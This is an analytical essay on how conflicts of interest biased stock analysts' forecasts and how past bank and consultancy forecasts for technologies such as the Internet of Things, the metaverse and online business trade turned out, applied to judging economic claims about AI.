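Investors rarely pay directly for stock analysts' research. Banks have mostly funded it from fees for share offerings and mergers and from commissions on trades. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) reports that in the 1990s, analysts who helped to win share offerings could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't. In surveys, about 75% of executives who had taken companies public said that the research department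 and its analyst's reputation were key reasons for choosing a bank. A Morgan Stanley memo that reached the *Wall Street Journal* in 1992 gave the firm's policy as "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

Analysts also have a reputation to protect. Fund managers rank them every year in a poll by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, and a high rank raises their pay. But the magazine's criteria cover short-term share performance and annual earnings forecasts, but not long-term growth, as Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (2000) point out in *The Relation Between Analysts' Forecasts of Long-Term Earnings Growth and Stock Price*. An analyst therefore risks less embarrassment by exaggerating growth over the next five years than by exaggerating next quarter's profit, which will be reported within months.

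### How large the bias was

Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. Over the following year, analysts issued 214 new buy recommendations on these companies, 112 from the bank that had led the company's offering and 102 from other firms. The table compares the average return on the recommended shares with the return on companies of similar size.

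| Period | Recommended by the lead underwriter | Recommended by another firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to a year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client most wants help. Over the following year, their picks returned 18.4 percentage points less than non-underwriters' picks, or 15.5 points less after adjusting for company size, industry and timing. The underwriters had inspected these companies before the offering, so their advice could have been better than anyone else's. Twelve of the 14 largest underwriters gave better advice about other banks' clients than about their own, so lack of skill doesn't explain why their advice was worse.

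The result doesn't show that the analysts meant to mislead anyone, because companies may hire the bank that values them most highly, so a bank can end up with clients it honestly overrates. When the researchers described their findings to 26 finance professionals and asked which explanation was more convincing, 23 chose a deliberate response to the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers went against their own interest, but they were still guesses about other people's motives.

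Long-term growth forecasts were also far too high. Dechow and colleagues examined 1,179 share offerings from 1981 to 1990, most of them by companies that already had shares on the market. Analysts forecast that earnings would grow by an average of 16.2% a year over the next five years, but they grew by 5.7%. At those rates, a company earning $100 million would earn $132 million after five years instead of the forecast $212 million.

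| Who made the forecast | Forecasts | Average overestimate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead underwriter's analyst, no others forecasting | 131 | 14.8 |
| Lead underwriter's analyst, others also forecasting | 491 | 14.3 |
| Other analysts, underwriter's analyst also forecasting | 2,938 | 10.5 |
| Other analysts, underwriter's analyst not forecasting | 3,609 | 10.0 |

The other analysts overestimated growth by about 10 points, and the underwriters' analysts overestimated it by about 4 points more. Lowering the underwriters' forecasts to match the others would therefore have removed less than a third of their error.

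Some of those other analysts worked for banks that hoped to win the next offering, so the 4 points probably understate the effect of conflicts. But analysts also overestimated growth, by a smaller amount, in years when companies sold no shares, which suggests that part of the error was ordinary optimism. The true errors were probably larger, because the study could include only companies that had five more years of data and were profitable at the start and end of that period.

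The underwriters' forecasts were also higher when the bank's fee was a larger percentage of the offering, which fits the idea that companies were paying for favourable research. But small, fast-growing companies may pay higher percentage fees and attract higher forecasts for other reasons.

Short-term earnings forecasts show a very different pattern. Agrawal and Chen's *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality* (2012) used more than 170,000 quarterly forecasts and 38,000 long-term ones from 1994 to 2003. For each analyst's employer, it measured the shares of revenue from investment banking and from trading commissions. One analyst's forecast can hardly change those shares, so the method avoids the problem that companies may choose banks whose analysts already like them.

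Neither share of revenue was related to the bias or accuracy of quarterly forecasts, even for technology companies or during the boom of the late 1990s. The median quarterly forecast was too low by about 1.3 cents for a $50 share. But long-term growth forecasts were higher at firms that depended more on commissions. The researchers think analysts protect their reputations when an error would soon be obvious and give in to pressure when it wouldn't.

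They found no such effect from investment banking. Their result may differ from that of Dechow and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. An offering that the bank is managing that month may matter much more to an analyst than the bank's general dependence on underwriting.

### Commissions as a second source of bias

Optimistic research generates more trading than pessimistic research because anyone can buy a share, but usually only its owners sell it. Other investors can bet against a company by borrowing its shares and selling them, but this is expensive, and such sales made up only about a tenth of trading on the New York Stock Exchange from 1994 to 2001. So even a broker that has never managed a share offering gains from its analysts' optimism.

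Analysts can also generate trades by revising their forecasts often. Agrawal and Chen found that analysts at commission-dependent firms revised their quarterly forecasts more frequently, and further tests suggested they did so more often to generate trades than to inform investors. A forecaster following a broker's AI research should therefore not treat each update as new evidence.

Trading commissions may bias analysts more than underwriting does. Cowen, Groysberg and Healy found in 2006 that firms that did both underwriting and brokerage issued less optimistic forecasts and recommendations than brokers with no investment bank, possibly because large banks have more reputation to lose. A reader who checks only whether a bank has sold shares for an AI company will miss its trading commissions, which are an important part of its stake.

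### Telling a sincere optimist from a strategic one

An analyst may write "buy" out of sincere optimism or to sell the stock. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007; data extended to 2008 in a later revision) tries to separate these motives by comparing the recommendation and the earnings forecast that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day. A sincere optimist should be more positive than other analysts in both, while a strategic analyst should exaggerate only the recommendation, because naive buyers act on the recommendation rather than the forecast.

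The researchers compared trades under $20,000, which mostly come from individuals, with trades over $50,000, which mostly come from institutions. Large traders discounted underwriters' recommendations and paid attention to whether an earnings forecast had gone up or down. Small traders took recommendations at face value and bought after any new earnings forecast, even a lower one. An analyst who exaggerated an earnings forecast would therefore have gained little from small traders and lost credibility with large ones.

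Companies also have a reason to want low earnings forecasts, because beating a forecast makes them look successful. *Analysts' Conflict of Interest and Biases in Earnings Forecasts* found a pattern in the 1990s consistent with analysts adjusting their forecasts to help companies avoid disappointing the market. A financial stake can therefore push one of an analyst's numbers up and another down.

#### How the test works

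Suppose other analysts rate a company 3.8 on average, where 5 is "strong buy", and expect earnings of $2.10 a share. One analyst rates it 5 but forecasts only $2.00, and the share costs $50. The rating is 1.2 above average. The forecast is 10 cents below average, or 0.2% of the share price, so it scores −0.2. Malmendier and Shanthikumar subtract −0.2 from 1.2 to get 1.4, and treat any positive result as a sign of strategic distortion.

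The main comparison covered companies that had recently sold shares and analysts whose employers had underwritten some of those sales but not others. When the analysts' employer had no underwriting connection to a company, a more positive recommendation went with a slightly more positive earnings forecast, though the link was not statistically significant. When their employer was the underwriter, a more positive recommendation went with a more negative forecast. The difference between the two cases was only just significant, but it is hard to explain if the analysts simply admired their employers' clients.

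The timing of analysts' updates supports the same conclusion. Underwriters' analysts left "strong buy" recommendations in place 40 days longer than other analysts did, yet updated their earnings forecasts at almost the same speed. They evidently took in the news but delayed changing their recommendations, which were the output small investors followed.

#### How much the test proves

The score was positive in 56% of cases, which the researchers call widespread strategic distortion, but a meaningless score would be positive about half the time. The scale is also somewhat arbitrary. If the analyst in the example had forecast $2.20 instead of $2.00, both outputs would have been optimistic, but the score would still have been 1.0.

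Repeat behaviour is better evidence. Analysts with a positive score for a company had a 62% chance of a positive score for it the next time, compared with 49% for other analysts. When older recommendations are included, the figures are 75% and 34%. Analysts with a positive score for one company were only slightly more likely to have one for a different company (55% compared with 51%). This pattern fits a response to a particular client better than a fixed personality trait, although an honest, lasting view of one company could also produce some of the repetition.

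Analysts who had distorted before were about as likely to do so again whether they worked for the underwriter (63%) or not (61%). An analyst's own record was therefore a better guide to future distortion than the employer's client list.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that underwriters' analysts also had lower long-term growth forecasts than other analysts. An honest expectation of a bad year followed by strong growth therefore doesn't explain why they combined "buy" recommendations with low earnings forecasts. But this finding conflicts with the table from the 1980s, in which underwriters' analysts were the most optimistic about growth. The newer study counts an analyst as connected for up to five years after an offering, while the older one looked only at the months around it, so analysts may exaggerate growth forecasts only around the time of the offering. Their habits may also have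 changed between the two periods.

Even when the test detects strategy, the lower number may not be the analyst's true belief, because a public "buy" rating and a low earnings forecast may both be meant to please the same client. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted a company's business gave too much weight to the company's own guidance in their short-term forecasts. This made their forecasts less accurate, and on average their banks later won more underwriting work.

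### Public advice and private advice

An analyst may also tell important clients something different in private. During the dot-com boom, Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch recommended internet shares to the public while calling some of them "dogs" in emails. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2022) looks for the same behaviour in China, where fund managers vote for the best analysts in a yearly competition.

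The researchers had the individual votes but couldn't listen to the conversations, so they measured how many of the shares each manager sold were publicly recommended by a given analyst at the time. Managers were more likely to vote for an analyst when this measure was higher. Moving from the lower quarter to the upper quarter raised the chance of getting a manager's first-choice vote by about 10% of its average level. If managers knew only the public advice, they should have thought less of an analyst whose recommendations they kept rejecting.

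The link was stronger for managers who invested less in the analyst's industry, and so probably knew less about it, and for funds that did a lot of business with the analyst's firm. It was also stronger when the recommended shares had later done badly. Those losses would have annoyed managers who relied on the public advice, but managers who had been warned privately would have been grateful.

The shares that these managers sold still rose 1.24% around the public recommendation, then lost most of the gain over the next 40 trading days. Someone who bought every recommended share earned 1.49 percentage points less over those weeks than managers who bought only the ones their favoured analysts presumably believed in. The evidence for private warnings is indirect, but it is hard to think of another reason for the votes.

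This behaviour makes public advice vaguer as well as more optimistic. Analysts use "buy" for shares they like and some they don't, much as "high" covered a wide range of values in the cheap-talk model. Subtracting an average bias can't show which shares they actually like, so a reader should also give the advice less weight.

### Whether professional investors see through it

Large investors who recognise bias can punish it. Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2005), in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research and the Moderating Role of Institutional Investors*, studied recommendations on 6,337 companies from 1994 to 2000. Recommendations were more positive when the analyst's bank had a large brokerage business or a relationship with the company. When institutions owned more of a company's shares, analysts made less positive recommendations, forecast earnings more accurately and reacted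 faster when the share price collapsed. The researchers' explanation is that institutions vote in analyst rankings and decide which brokers get their commissions.

The Chinese votes show the limit of this discipline. Institutions reward analysts who are useful to them, and those analysts can still mislead everyone else.

*Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008), which covers 110,493 recommendations by 4,089 analysts, provides the clearest evidence that investors allow for analysts' bias. Analysts made more positive recommendations when their employers depended more on investment banking or commissions, and the banking effect was strongest during the late-1990s bubble. But share prices rose less after upgrades by conflicted analysts than after upgrades by independent ones, and fell more after downgrades by conflicted analysts. The recommended shares' performance over the following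 year was unrelated to the size of the conflict, which suggests that investors had adjusted by about the right amount at the start.

Studies of share offerings suggest that investors adjust less for bias. In Michaely and Womack's sample, prices rose less after an underwriter's recommendation than after anyone else's, but the shares still did badly for a year. Dechow and colleagues found that shares performed poorly for five years after an offering, but not once they allowed for errors in growth forecasts, so investors seem to have believed those forecasts. Perhaps investors discount bias well for established companies with many professional owners and less well for new companies with short records, which would be a bad sign for AI shares. This explanation is tentative because the studies also cover different periods and define conflicts differently.

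### What the reforms of 2002 and 2003 changed

After the dot-com crash, American regulators tried to remove the conflict of interest instead of leaving investors to discount it. New rules began to separate research from investment banking in 2002. In April 2003, ten of the largest Wall Street firms agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle charges that their analysts had issued optimistic research to win business. Analysts could no longer join bankers' sales pitches, the two departments needed separate managers, and the firms had to base analysts' pay on the quality of their research. Firms also had to disclose in each report any banking business they had with the company it covered.

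Analysts' bias fell but didn't disappear. *Gender composition and conflicts of interest in the financial industry* (Charalambous, Duboisée de Ricquebourg and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies which found that recommendations became less optimistic, especially at the firms that had paid penalties, but that analysts still avoided negative recommendations on their employers' clients. In a 2015 survey, 44% of analysts said that success in winning underwriting business or commissions affected their pay.

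Charalambous and colleagues found that, after 2004, analysts still set higher target prices for their employers' banking clients than other analysts did. The gap was smaller at firms where more of the analysts were women, and male analysts there were less optimistic too. When a merger raised the share of women, the analysts who stayed became less optimistic. They conclude that a firm's culture affects bias, although mergers also change many other things. Banks with the same formal rules may therefore differ in how biased their analysts are.

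#### Conflicts can come with information

The settlement included $430 million for research from independent firms. Independent analysts have less reason to exaggerate, but they may also know less. Jacob, Rock and Weber found in 2008 that analysts at investment banks made more accurate and less optimistic short-term earnings forecasts than those at independent firms. Banks can afford better analysts and more research support, and they learn about companies by working for them.

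Bad news from a conflicted source can be especially useful. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman found in 2007 that investment banks' upgrades did worse than those from firms without investment banking, while their downgrades did better. An investor who ignored the banks because of their conflicts would have avoided some poor buying advice, but would also have missed some good warnings and the banks' more accurate quarterly forecasts.

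The reforms did improve the most biased recommendations. Kadan and co-authors found that underwriters' recommendations became more informative as well as less optimistic. But a rule that separates analysts from bankers also prevents them from learning what the bankers know. The same trade-off applies to economists at AI laboratories, whose employers give them both a financial stake and data that nobody else has, so a reader who discards their work because of the stake also loses the data.

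### Applying this to reports on AI

The size of these errors can't be used to adjust claims about AI. For example, a 10-point overestimate of company earnings growth is no reason to subtract 10 points from a GDP forecast. The ranking of outputs by bias is more useful, because the incentives behind it are similar. Bias was largest in outputs that were vague, about the distant future, hard to check against results, or aimed at the public.

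| Analyst's output | When the outcome is known | Evidence on bias | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | No fixed date | Upward, especially for clients | A public report on AI as an investment theme |
| Long-term growth | Three to five years, but rankings ignore it | Strongly upward around share offerings | AI's effect on GDP over ten years |
| Target price | About a year | Higher for clients, even after the reforms | AI spending next year |
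| Quarterly earnings | Weeks or months | Little, sometimes downward | GDP growth next quarter |

A forecaster should therefore discount each of a bank's numbers separately. An estimate of what AI will do by 2040 may need a large adjustment for the bank's stake, even though its forecast of next quarter's growth may need none.

#### A two-tongues test for banks

The same bank often publishes a report on AI for a wide audience, a regular forecast of economic growth and detailed research for paying clients. A forecaster can use them to look for strategic optimism:

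1. Collect all three from about the same date, and write down who produced each one.
2. Convert them to the same unit, region and years, and note any conditions, such as widespread adoption.
3. Compare each number with what other forecasters said about the same quantity at that time. The test depends on whether the bank is unusually optimistic in one place and not in another.
4. Work out what the growth forecast should be if the bank believes its AI report.
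5. Repeat this for several years, because a single mismatch means little.

Suppose a bank estimates in a report on AI that widespread adoption will add 1.5 points a year to growth in the early 2030s, while other banks estimate 0.5. If economists at all the banks give widespread adoption a 60% chance, this bank's growth forecast for those years should be about 0.6 points above the others. If the forecasts are the same, the bank may expect something else to slow growth, such as a shrinking workforce. If it gives no such reason, the forecaster should rely more on the bank's growth forecast than on its AI report. If both the AI estimate and the growth forecast are high, the optimism is probably sincere, but it may still be wrong.

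The test can easily mislead, as Goldman Sachs's forecasts show. The gap between the bank's estimate of 1.5 points a year from AI and its low forecast of US growth for this decade seems like a conflict, but it is weak evidence of strategic bias. The 1.5 points apply only after widespread adoption, and the bank's economists openly published their much smaller estimate for the period to 2034.

The test is also harder to apply to banks than to analysts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared two statements by one person on one day. Different teams usually write a bank's AI report and its growth forecast, so the two may differ only because the teams disagree. Private doubts are most likely to appear in client research, which outsiders often can't get.

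The largest difference is that claims about AI's economic impact lack feedback. Analysts are fairly honest in their quarterly forecasts because the company's results soon expose a bad one. A claim about GDP in 2035 can't be checked until then, when the people who made it may have changed jobs. Even then, nobody will observe how much the economy would have grown without AI. Analysts' long-term earnings forecasts are therefore a better guide to such claims than their quarterly ones. The long-term forecasts were 10 points too high even among analysts with no underwriting tie.

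## How past technology forecasts by banks and consultancies turned out

Banks and consultancies have spent decades forecasting how large new technologies would become, and some of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened. They can serve as a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to guide a forecast. If earlier technologies usually turned out half as large as these firms predicted, a forecaster should expect AI to fall short of their estimates by a similar proportion, unless there is a specific reason to think AI is different.

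### How to build a reference class

The work is mostly clerical, and the order matters.

1. Write an inclusion rule before looking up any outcomes. One example is "every dollar forecast of a new technology's market or economic value, at least four years ahead, that ten named firms published from 1995 to 2015". Then search the firms' archives and take everything that fits, including the forecasts nobody remembers.
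2. Record each forecast as first published, with its range, date, definition and conditions. Firms revise their forecasts as the date approaches, and the later versions look better.
3. Choose how to measure the outcome, preferably with data from someone other than the forecaster.
4. Divide the outcome by the forecast. A ratio of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0.5 means that the technology turned out half as large as predicted.

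It is better to average the logarithms of the ratios of outcome to forecast than the ratios themselves, because equally large errors in opposite directions then cancel out. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are such errors, but their ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the forecasts look too low overall.

Forecasts that borrow from one another should count as one case, like the BIS and Goldman Sachs figures for AI's productivity gain.

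### The Internet of Things

In 2015 McKinsey estimated that the Internet of Things (sensors and machines connected to computer networks) could be worth $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. It later checked this forecast, which is unusual for a consultancy. *The Internet of Things* (Chui, Collins and Patel, 2021) compared the 2015 scenarios with what had happened by 2020.

| Year | 2015 estimate | 2021 estimate | Ratio, low ends | Ratio, high ends |
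|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.1–3.6 trillion | $0.74–1.6 trillion | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 2025 | $3.9–11.1 trillion | $2.8–6.3 trillion | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 2030 | None | $5.5–12.6 trillion | – | – |

McKinsey's headline finding was that users had captured $1.6 trillion of value by 2020, "in the lower end of the range" it forecast in 2015. But $1.6 trillion is the top of McKinsey's estimated range for 2020, and one passage of the report gives $1.3 trillion instead. The bottom of the 2020 range, $740 billion, is well below the lowest 2015 scenario. The midpoint of the 2020 estimate is half the midpoint of the 2015 forecast.

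The 2025 row compares one forecast with another, so its ratios are provisional. The original number matters because someone who looked up only the 2021 version would judge McKinsey against a maximum of $6.3 trillion, when the number that had circulated for six years was $11.1 trillion.

McKinsey both made the forecast and measured the outcome. It measured the outcome by asking experts how widely people used each application and how much it helped, so there is no public statistic to check the result against. Patel leads the firm's Internet of Things practice, Collins helps to lead it in North America, and the practice had served more than 350 large clients. They had an interest in a generous count, so the true ratio of outcome to forecast is more likely to be below a half than above it. McKinsey still deserves credit for admitting in *IoT value set to accelerate through 2030* (2021) that growth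 was slower than expected, although the title is optimistic.

The errors varied widely within this forecast. In homes, the high estimate for 2020 rose from $100 billion to $160 billion, mainly because robot vacuum cleaners and similar devices spread faster than expected. In vehicles, it fell from $460 billion to $120 billion. In factories, where some 70% of manufacturers hadn't got beyond pilot projects, it fell to about a third of the original. McKinsey's total was twice as high as it should have been, but halving the estimate for each setting would not have corrected these errors.

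McKinsey's estimate of the Internet of Things' economic value is the closest precedent for its estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year. Michael Chui worked on both. Both add up the potential value of many separate uses, and neither has a probability attached. The Internet of Things figures also include benefits to consumers that GDP leaves out, and McKinsey warned that they did not measure GDP or sales revenue.

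### The metaverse

The metaverse was meant to be a shared, three-dimensional successor to the internet, where people would work, shop and play. Interest surged in October 2021, when Facebook renamed itself Meta, and within a few months forecasts had reached trillions of dollars.

Ghose, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Metaverse and Money*, a report from the bank Citi, put the potential market at $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030. The calculation takes one line:

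market = world GDP × digital share of GDP × metaverse share of digital

The forecast put world GDP at about $128 trillion in 2030. In the low estimate, digital activity makes up 20% of GDP and the metaverse makes up 30% of digital activity, which gives $7.7 trillion. In the high estimate, those shares are 25% and 40%, which gives $12.8 trillion.

The digital share was based on a 2017 study by Oxford Economics and Huawei, which sells network equipment. US government statisticians, using a narrower definition, had put the digital share of the American economy at 10% in 2018. Using that figure would cut Citi's range to $3.8–5.1 trillion. For the metaverse share, Ghose and colleagues noted that smartphones made up about a third of mobile phones seven years after their launch, and assumed that the metaverse could do as well. Neither share came from evidence about the metaverse, and the same method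 would value any technology in the trillions if it were assumed to capture a third of the internet.

The report supported its range with the opinions of outside experts, most of whom ran or invested in metaverse and cryptocurrency businesses. Newspapers mostly ignored its much lower estimate of $1 trillion to $2 trillion for a metaverse that people enter only through headsets. Citi's *Life, the Metaverse and Everything* (2022) clearly labels the unit that produced the work "non-independent" and explains that the unit's output is not investment research.

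Goldman Sachs used the same method. *Framing the Future of Web 3.0* (Ng, Steiger and colleagues, 2021) assumed that 15% to 33% of the digital economy would move into virtual worlds and that the digital economy would grow as a result, which gave a range of $2.6 trillion to $12.5 trillion. In a 2022 Goldman Sachs podcast, *Understanding the Metaverse and Web 3.0*, the analyst Eric Sheridan reduced this range to a headline figure of $8 trillion. Reports such as *Citi says metaverse economy could be worth $13 trillion by 2030* (Morris, 2022) then cited that figure alongside Citi's.

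But Goldman's forecast covered roughly two decades, so 2030 is the wrong date to score it against. Ng and colleagues expected the change to take as long as the previous phase of the internet, "if not longer", and that phase was already 20 years old. Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Into the Metaverse* likewise gives $8 trillion "over the next two decades". The report also disclosed that Goldman had earned investment banking fees in the previous year from Meta, Snap and the games company Roblox, three of the companies with most to gain.

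McKinsey estimated that the metaverse could be worth up to $5 trillion in 2030, about the size of Japan's economy, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The Metaverse Is Coming, and It Could Be Worth Trillions* (2022). As evidence of momentum, McKinsey cited more than $120 billion of investment in the first five months of 2022. More than half of that was Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard, which makes ordinary video games.

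The best available measure of the market is S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Metaverse revenue forecast through 2028* (2024), which covers social games, headsets, remote collaboration and virtual models of machines and buildings. It estimates worldwide revenue at $17.5 billion in 2023 and forecasts $54.5 billion in 2028, a growth rate of 25.5% a year. At that rate, the market would reach about $86 billion in 2030, which is about 1% of the low end of Citi's range and under 2% of McKinsey's maximum. Citi's estimate using its narrow definition would also have been at least ten times too high.

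Meta put its own money behind the metaverse, and the division building it lost $88 billion from 2019 to 2025, including $19.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of a little over $2 billion (RTÉ, 2026). The division lost another $4.03 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and Meta cut a tenth of its staff that year. The spending was excellent evidence that Mark Zuckerberg believed in the metaverse, but it turned out to be a very poor guide to the metaverse's prospects.

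The 2030 forecasts aren't due yet. A defender of Citi could argue that its broad definition covers nearly everything people do online with a phone, but its forecast would then be meaningless.

### Online trade between businesses

In the winter of 1999–2000, with technology shares near their peak, banks and research firms issued competing forecasts of how much American companies would soon buy from one another online. *Business To Business (B2B) Commerce*, a teaching note from the McIntire School of Commerce, cites a Goldman Sachs report of November 1999 that forecast $1.5 trillion by 2004. A month later the Boston Consulting Group forecast $2.8 trillion by 2003, according to E-Commerce Times' *Forecasters Fuel Feeding Frenzy on B2B Projections*. Forrester's *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004* followed the firm's forecast, made the previous autumn, of $1.3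 trillion for 2003.

The research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide business-to-business e-commerce would grow from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004 (Datamation's *Worldwide B2B E-Commerce Market to Soar to $7 Trillion*). The market would have had to more than double every year, on average. North America accounted for $2.84 trillion of the 2004 forecast (InternetNews' *B2B Outlook in 2004*). Jupiter Communications predicted even more, over $6 trillion in the US by 2005 (InternetNews' *U.S. B2B Markets Predicted to Reach $6 Trillion in 2005*).

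These forecasts look surprisingly good at first. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Stats* put online trade between American businesses at $1,599 billion in 2003 and $1,821 billion in 2004. The ratio of actual to forecast trade was therefore 1.2 for Goldman, 0.67 for Forrester, 0.64 for Gartner and 0.57 for the Boston Consulting Group. Goldman, which was selling internet shares to the public at the time, seems to have been too cautious.

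The Census Bureau's figures are hard to compare with the forecasts because they include orders sent through electronic data interchange (EDI), a system that large companies had used since long before the web, often over private networks. The bureau reported that American manufacturers shipped $485 billion of goods ordered electronically in 1999, while Gartner put all online business trade in North America that year at $91 billion, so the two were plainly measuring different things. Forrester counted only trade in which the buyer placed the final order over the internet.

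No official figure separates internet orders from other online orders for the whole economy. Among wholesalers, electronic data interchange (EDI) accounted for 85% of online sales in 2004. If the same was true of manufacturers, and none of that EDI ran over the internet, internet trade was worth only about $270 billion. The ratio of actual to forecast trade would then be 0.10 for Forrester and, if Goldman also meant internet trade, 0.18 for Goldman. Some EDI did run over the internet, so Forrester's ratio was somewhere between 0.10 and 0.67. This uncertainty about what to count is larger than most people's estimates of bias.

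Forrester was also wrong about how companies would trade online. It expected one-to-one links between companies to lose ground after 2001 to open online marketplaces, which would take 53% of the trade by 2004. Wholesalers kept using one-to-one links instead. Checking only the forecast's total would therefore make Forrester look more accurate than it was.

The firms were also slow to back down. Well after the crash began, Gartner cut its worldwide forecast for 2004 from $7.29 trillion to only $6 trillion, and added a forecast of $8.5 trillion for 2005 (Pinsent Masons' *B2B e-commerce to reach $8.5 trillion in 2005*). E-Commerce Times correctly observed that Gartner's projection was consistent with the others, but the rival forecasts weren't independent confirmation. By the end of 2000, forecasts of total e-commerce in 2004 ranged from $963 billion to $4 trillion (MediaPost's *B2B Better Than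 Not 2B* (2001)).

### Internet traffic doubling every 100 days

During the same boom, investors and officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days or every three months. Anyone with the data could have checked this, since it was a claim about the present. Andrew Odlyzko's *Internet growth* found that traffic was doubling about once a year.

Doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by 12.5 in a year (2^3.65). The actual multiple was about 2, or 0.16 of the claimed one. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2000, the claimed rate would have multiplied traffic by about 2,000, while Odlyzko's estimates for the main American networks show growth of about eight times.

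In a 2010 message to network engineers, *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, Odlyzko traced the claim about traffic growth through an April 1998 US Department of Commerce paper to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, one of the largest network companies. By 2000, O'Dell was saying that the capacity of UUNET's network doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year, while traffic only doubled each year. People who repeated the capacity figure as a traffic figure presented a sign of overbuilding as a sign of demand.

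Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNET, replied that she had heard O'Dell make the claim and understood him to mean UUNET's own traffic, not the whole internet's. If she was right, the people who quoted the claim introduced the error by copying it wrongly, as has happened in today's lists of AI forecasts, and much of the blame would shift to them from the company.

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days or so had once been true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, which matches that rate, but then slowed to doubling yearly. The old rate still appeared in an official document in 1998, and people were still using it in 2000. In March of that year, even the London Internet Exchange's chairman said its traffic doubled every 100 days, when the exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200.

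Odlyzko worked for AT&T, which competed with UUNET's parent company, WorldCom, so his employer stood to gain from discrediting the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. But he published his estimates year by year, and the people repeating the claim never produced any data.

### Forecasts that were far too low

The best-known forecasting failure in telecommunications was an underestimate. Around 1980, McKinsey told AT&T that about 900,000 mobile phones would be in use by 2000. The US alone had about 109 million subscribers by the end of that year, about 120 times the forecast. *The Economist* described the forecast in 1999 as one for the whole world, in which case the actual number was over 800 times as high. AT&T stayed out of the business and later spent more than $11 billion to buy its way back in.

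McKinsey reportedly based its forecast for AT&T on the mobile phones of the day, which were heavy and expensive and had poor batteries, and assumed they wouldn't improve much. Aghion and Bunel faulted Acemoglu's AI estimate for a similar assumption about computing costs. McKinsey's forecast was wrong even though the firm had no obvious reason to understate the number, since AT&T wanted advice for its own investment. But the report was private and survives only in retellings, so the case would fail the rule that a forecast be recorded as first published.

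The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected in 2010 that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar panels by 2024. The world passed that level in early 2015 and had roughly 1,860 gigawatts by the end of 2024, about ten times the projection. The agency underestimated solar growth year after year. It describes its scenarios as consequences of government policy rather than predictions, but most readers used them as forecasts. Some of the gap exists because governments later subsidised solar power more than they had announced.

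Groups with a stake in solar power forecast its growth better than official forecasters did. *Solar Generation 6* (2011), published by the European solar industry's trade association and the campaign group Greenpeace, gave scenarios of about 345 and 690 gigawatts of solar capacity for 2020. The actual figure was a little over 700. A reader who rejected the industry's numbers because of its stake and relied on the official ones because they were neutral would have ended up with a much less accurate forecast.

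This record doesn't show that lobbies forecast best, because the industry offered several scenarios and we can pick out the boldest only in hindsight. Other energy enthusiasts were just as confident. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose job included promoting nuclear power, expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but there were about 100.

### What the systematic studies found

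Famous cases can't show how often forecasts fail. For that, someone has to collect a large number of forecasts and score them all.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and co-authors tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, including its method, its time horizon and where it was published, were related to its accuracy. Only method and time horizon were. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and accuracy was higher over shorter horizons. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts from government documents were vaguer than the rest but came true about as often.

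That last result doesn't show that a forecast's source is irrelevant, because Fye and co-authors compared types of publication rather than financial stakes. They also mostly scored forecasts on whether and when a technology would appear, whereas a bank's stake is more likely to affect how much money it says the technology will make.

The accuracy of technology forecasts depends heavily on the subject. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel score the list in 2002, and it judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found a similar divide. Overall accuracy was high, but forecasts about gathering and processing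 information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects such as weapons and vehicles.

People have been fairly good at foreseeing what computers would be able to do, which is encouraging for forecasts of AI's capabilities. The Internet of Things and online trade forecasts also got the technology right, since the sensors and ordering systems worked, but they were wrong about how fast companies would reorganise around the technology.

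Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed this literature for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2019, was more doubtful about how much anyone can learn from it. Most old forecasts that look ten or more years ahead are too vague to score, few include probabilities, and scorers often have to decide what the forecaster meant. He concluded that the evidence doesn't settle whether people can forecast that far ahead with useful accuracy. His objection applies less to dollar forecasts because they give a number, although the case of online trade shows that even a number can be open to wide interpretation.

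### The ratios together

| Forecast | As first published | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet of Things, 2020 (McKinsey) | $1.1–3.6 trillion | $0.74–1.6 trillion | 0.5 |
| US online business trade, 2004 (Goldman Sachs) | $1.5 trillion | $0.27–1.8 trillion | 0.2–1.2 |
| US online business trade, 2004 (Forrester) | $2.7 trillion | $0.27–1.8 trillion | 0.1–0.7 |
| Metaverse, 2030 (Citi) | $8–13 trillion | Heading for about $0.09 trillion | 0.01, provisional |
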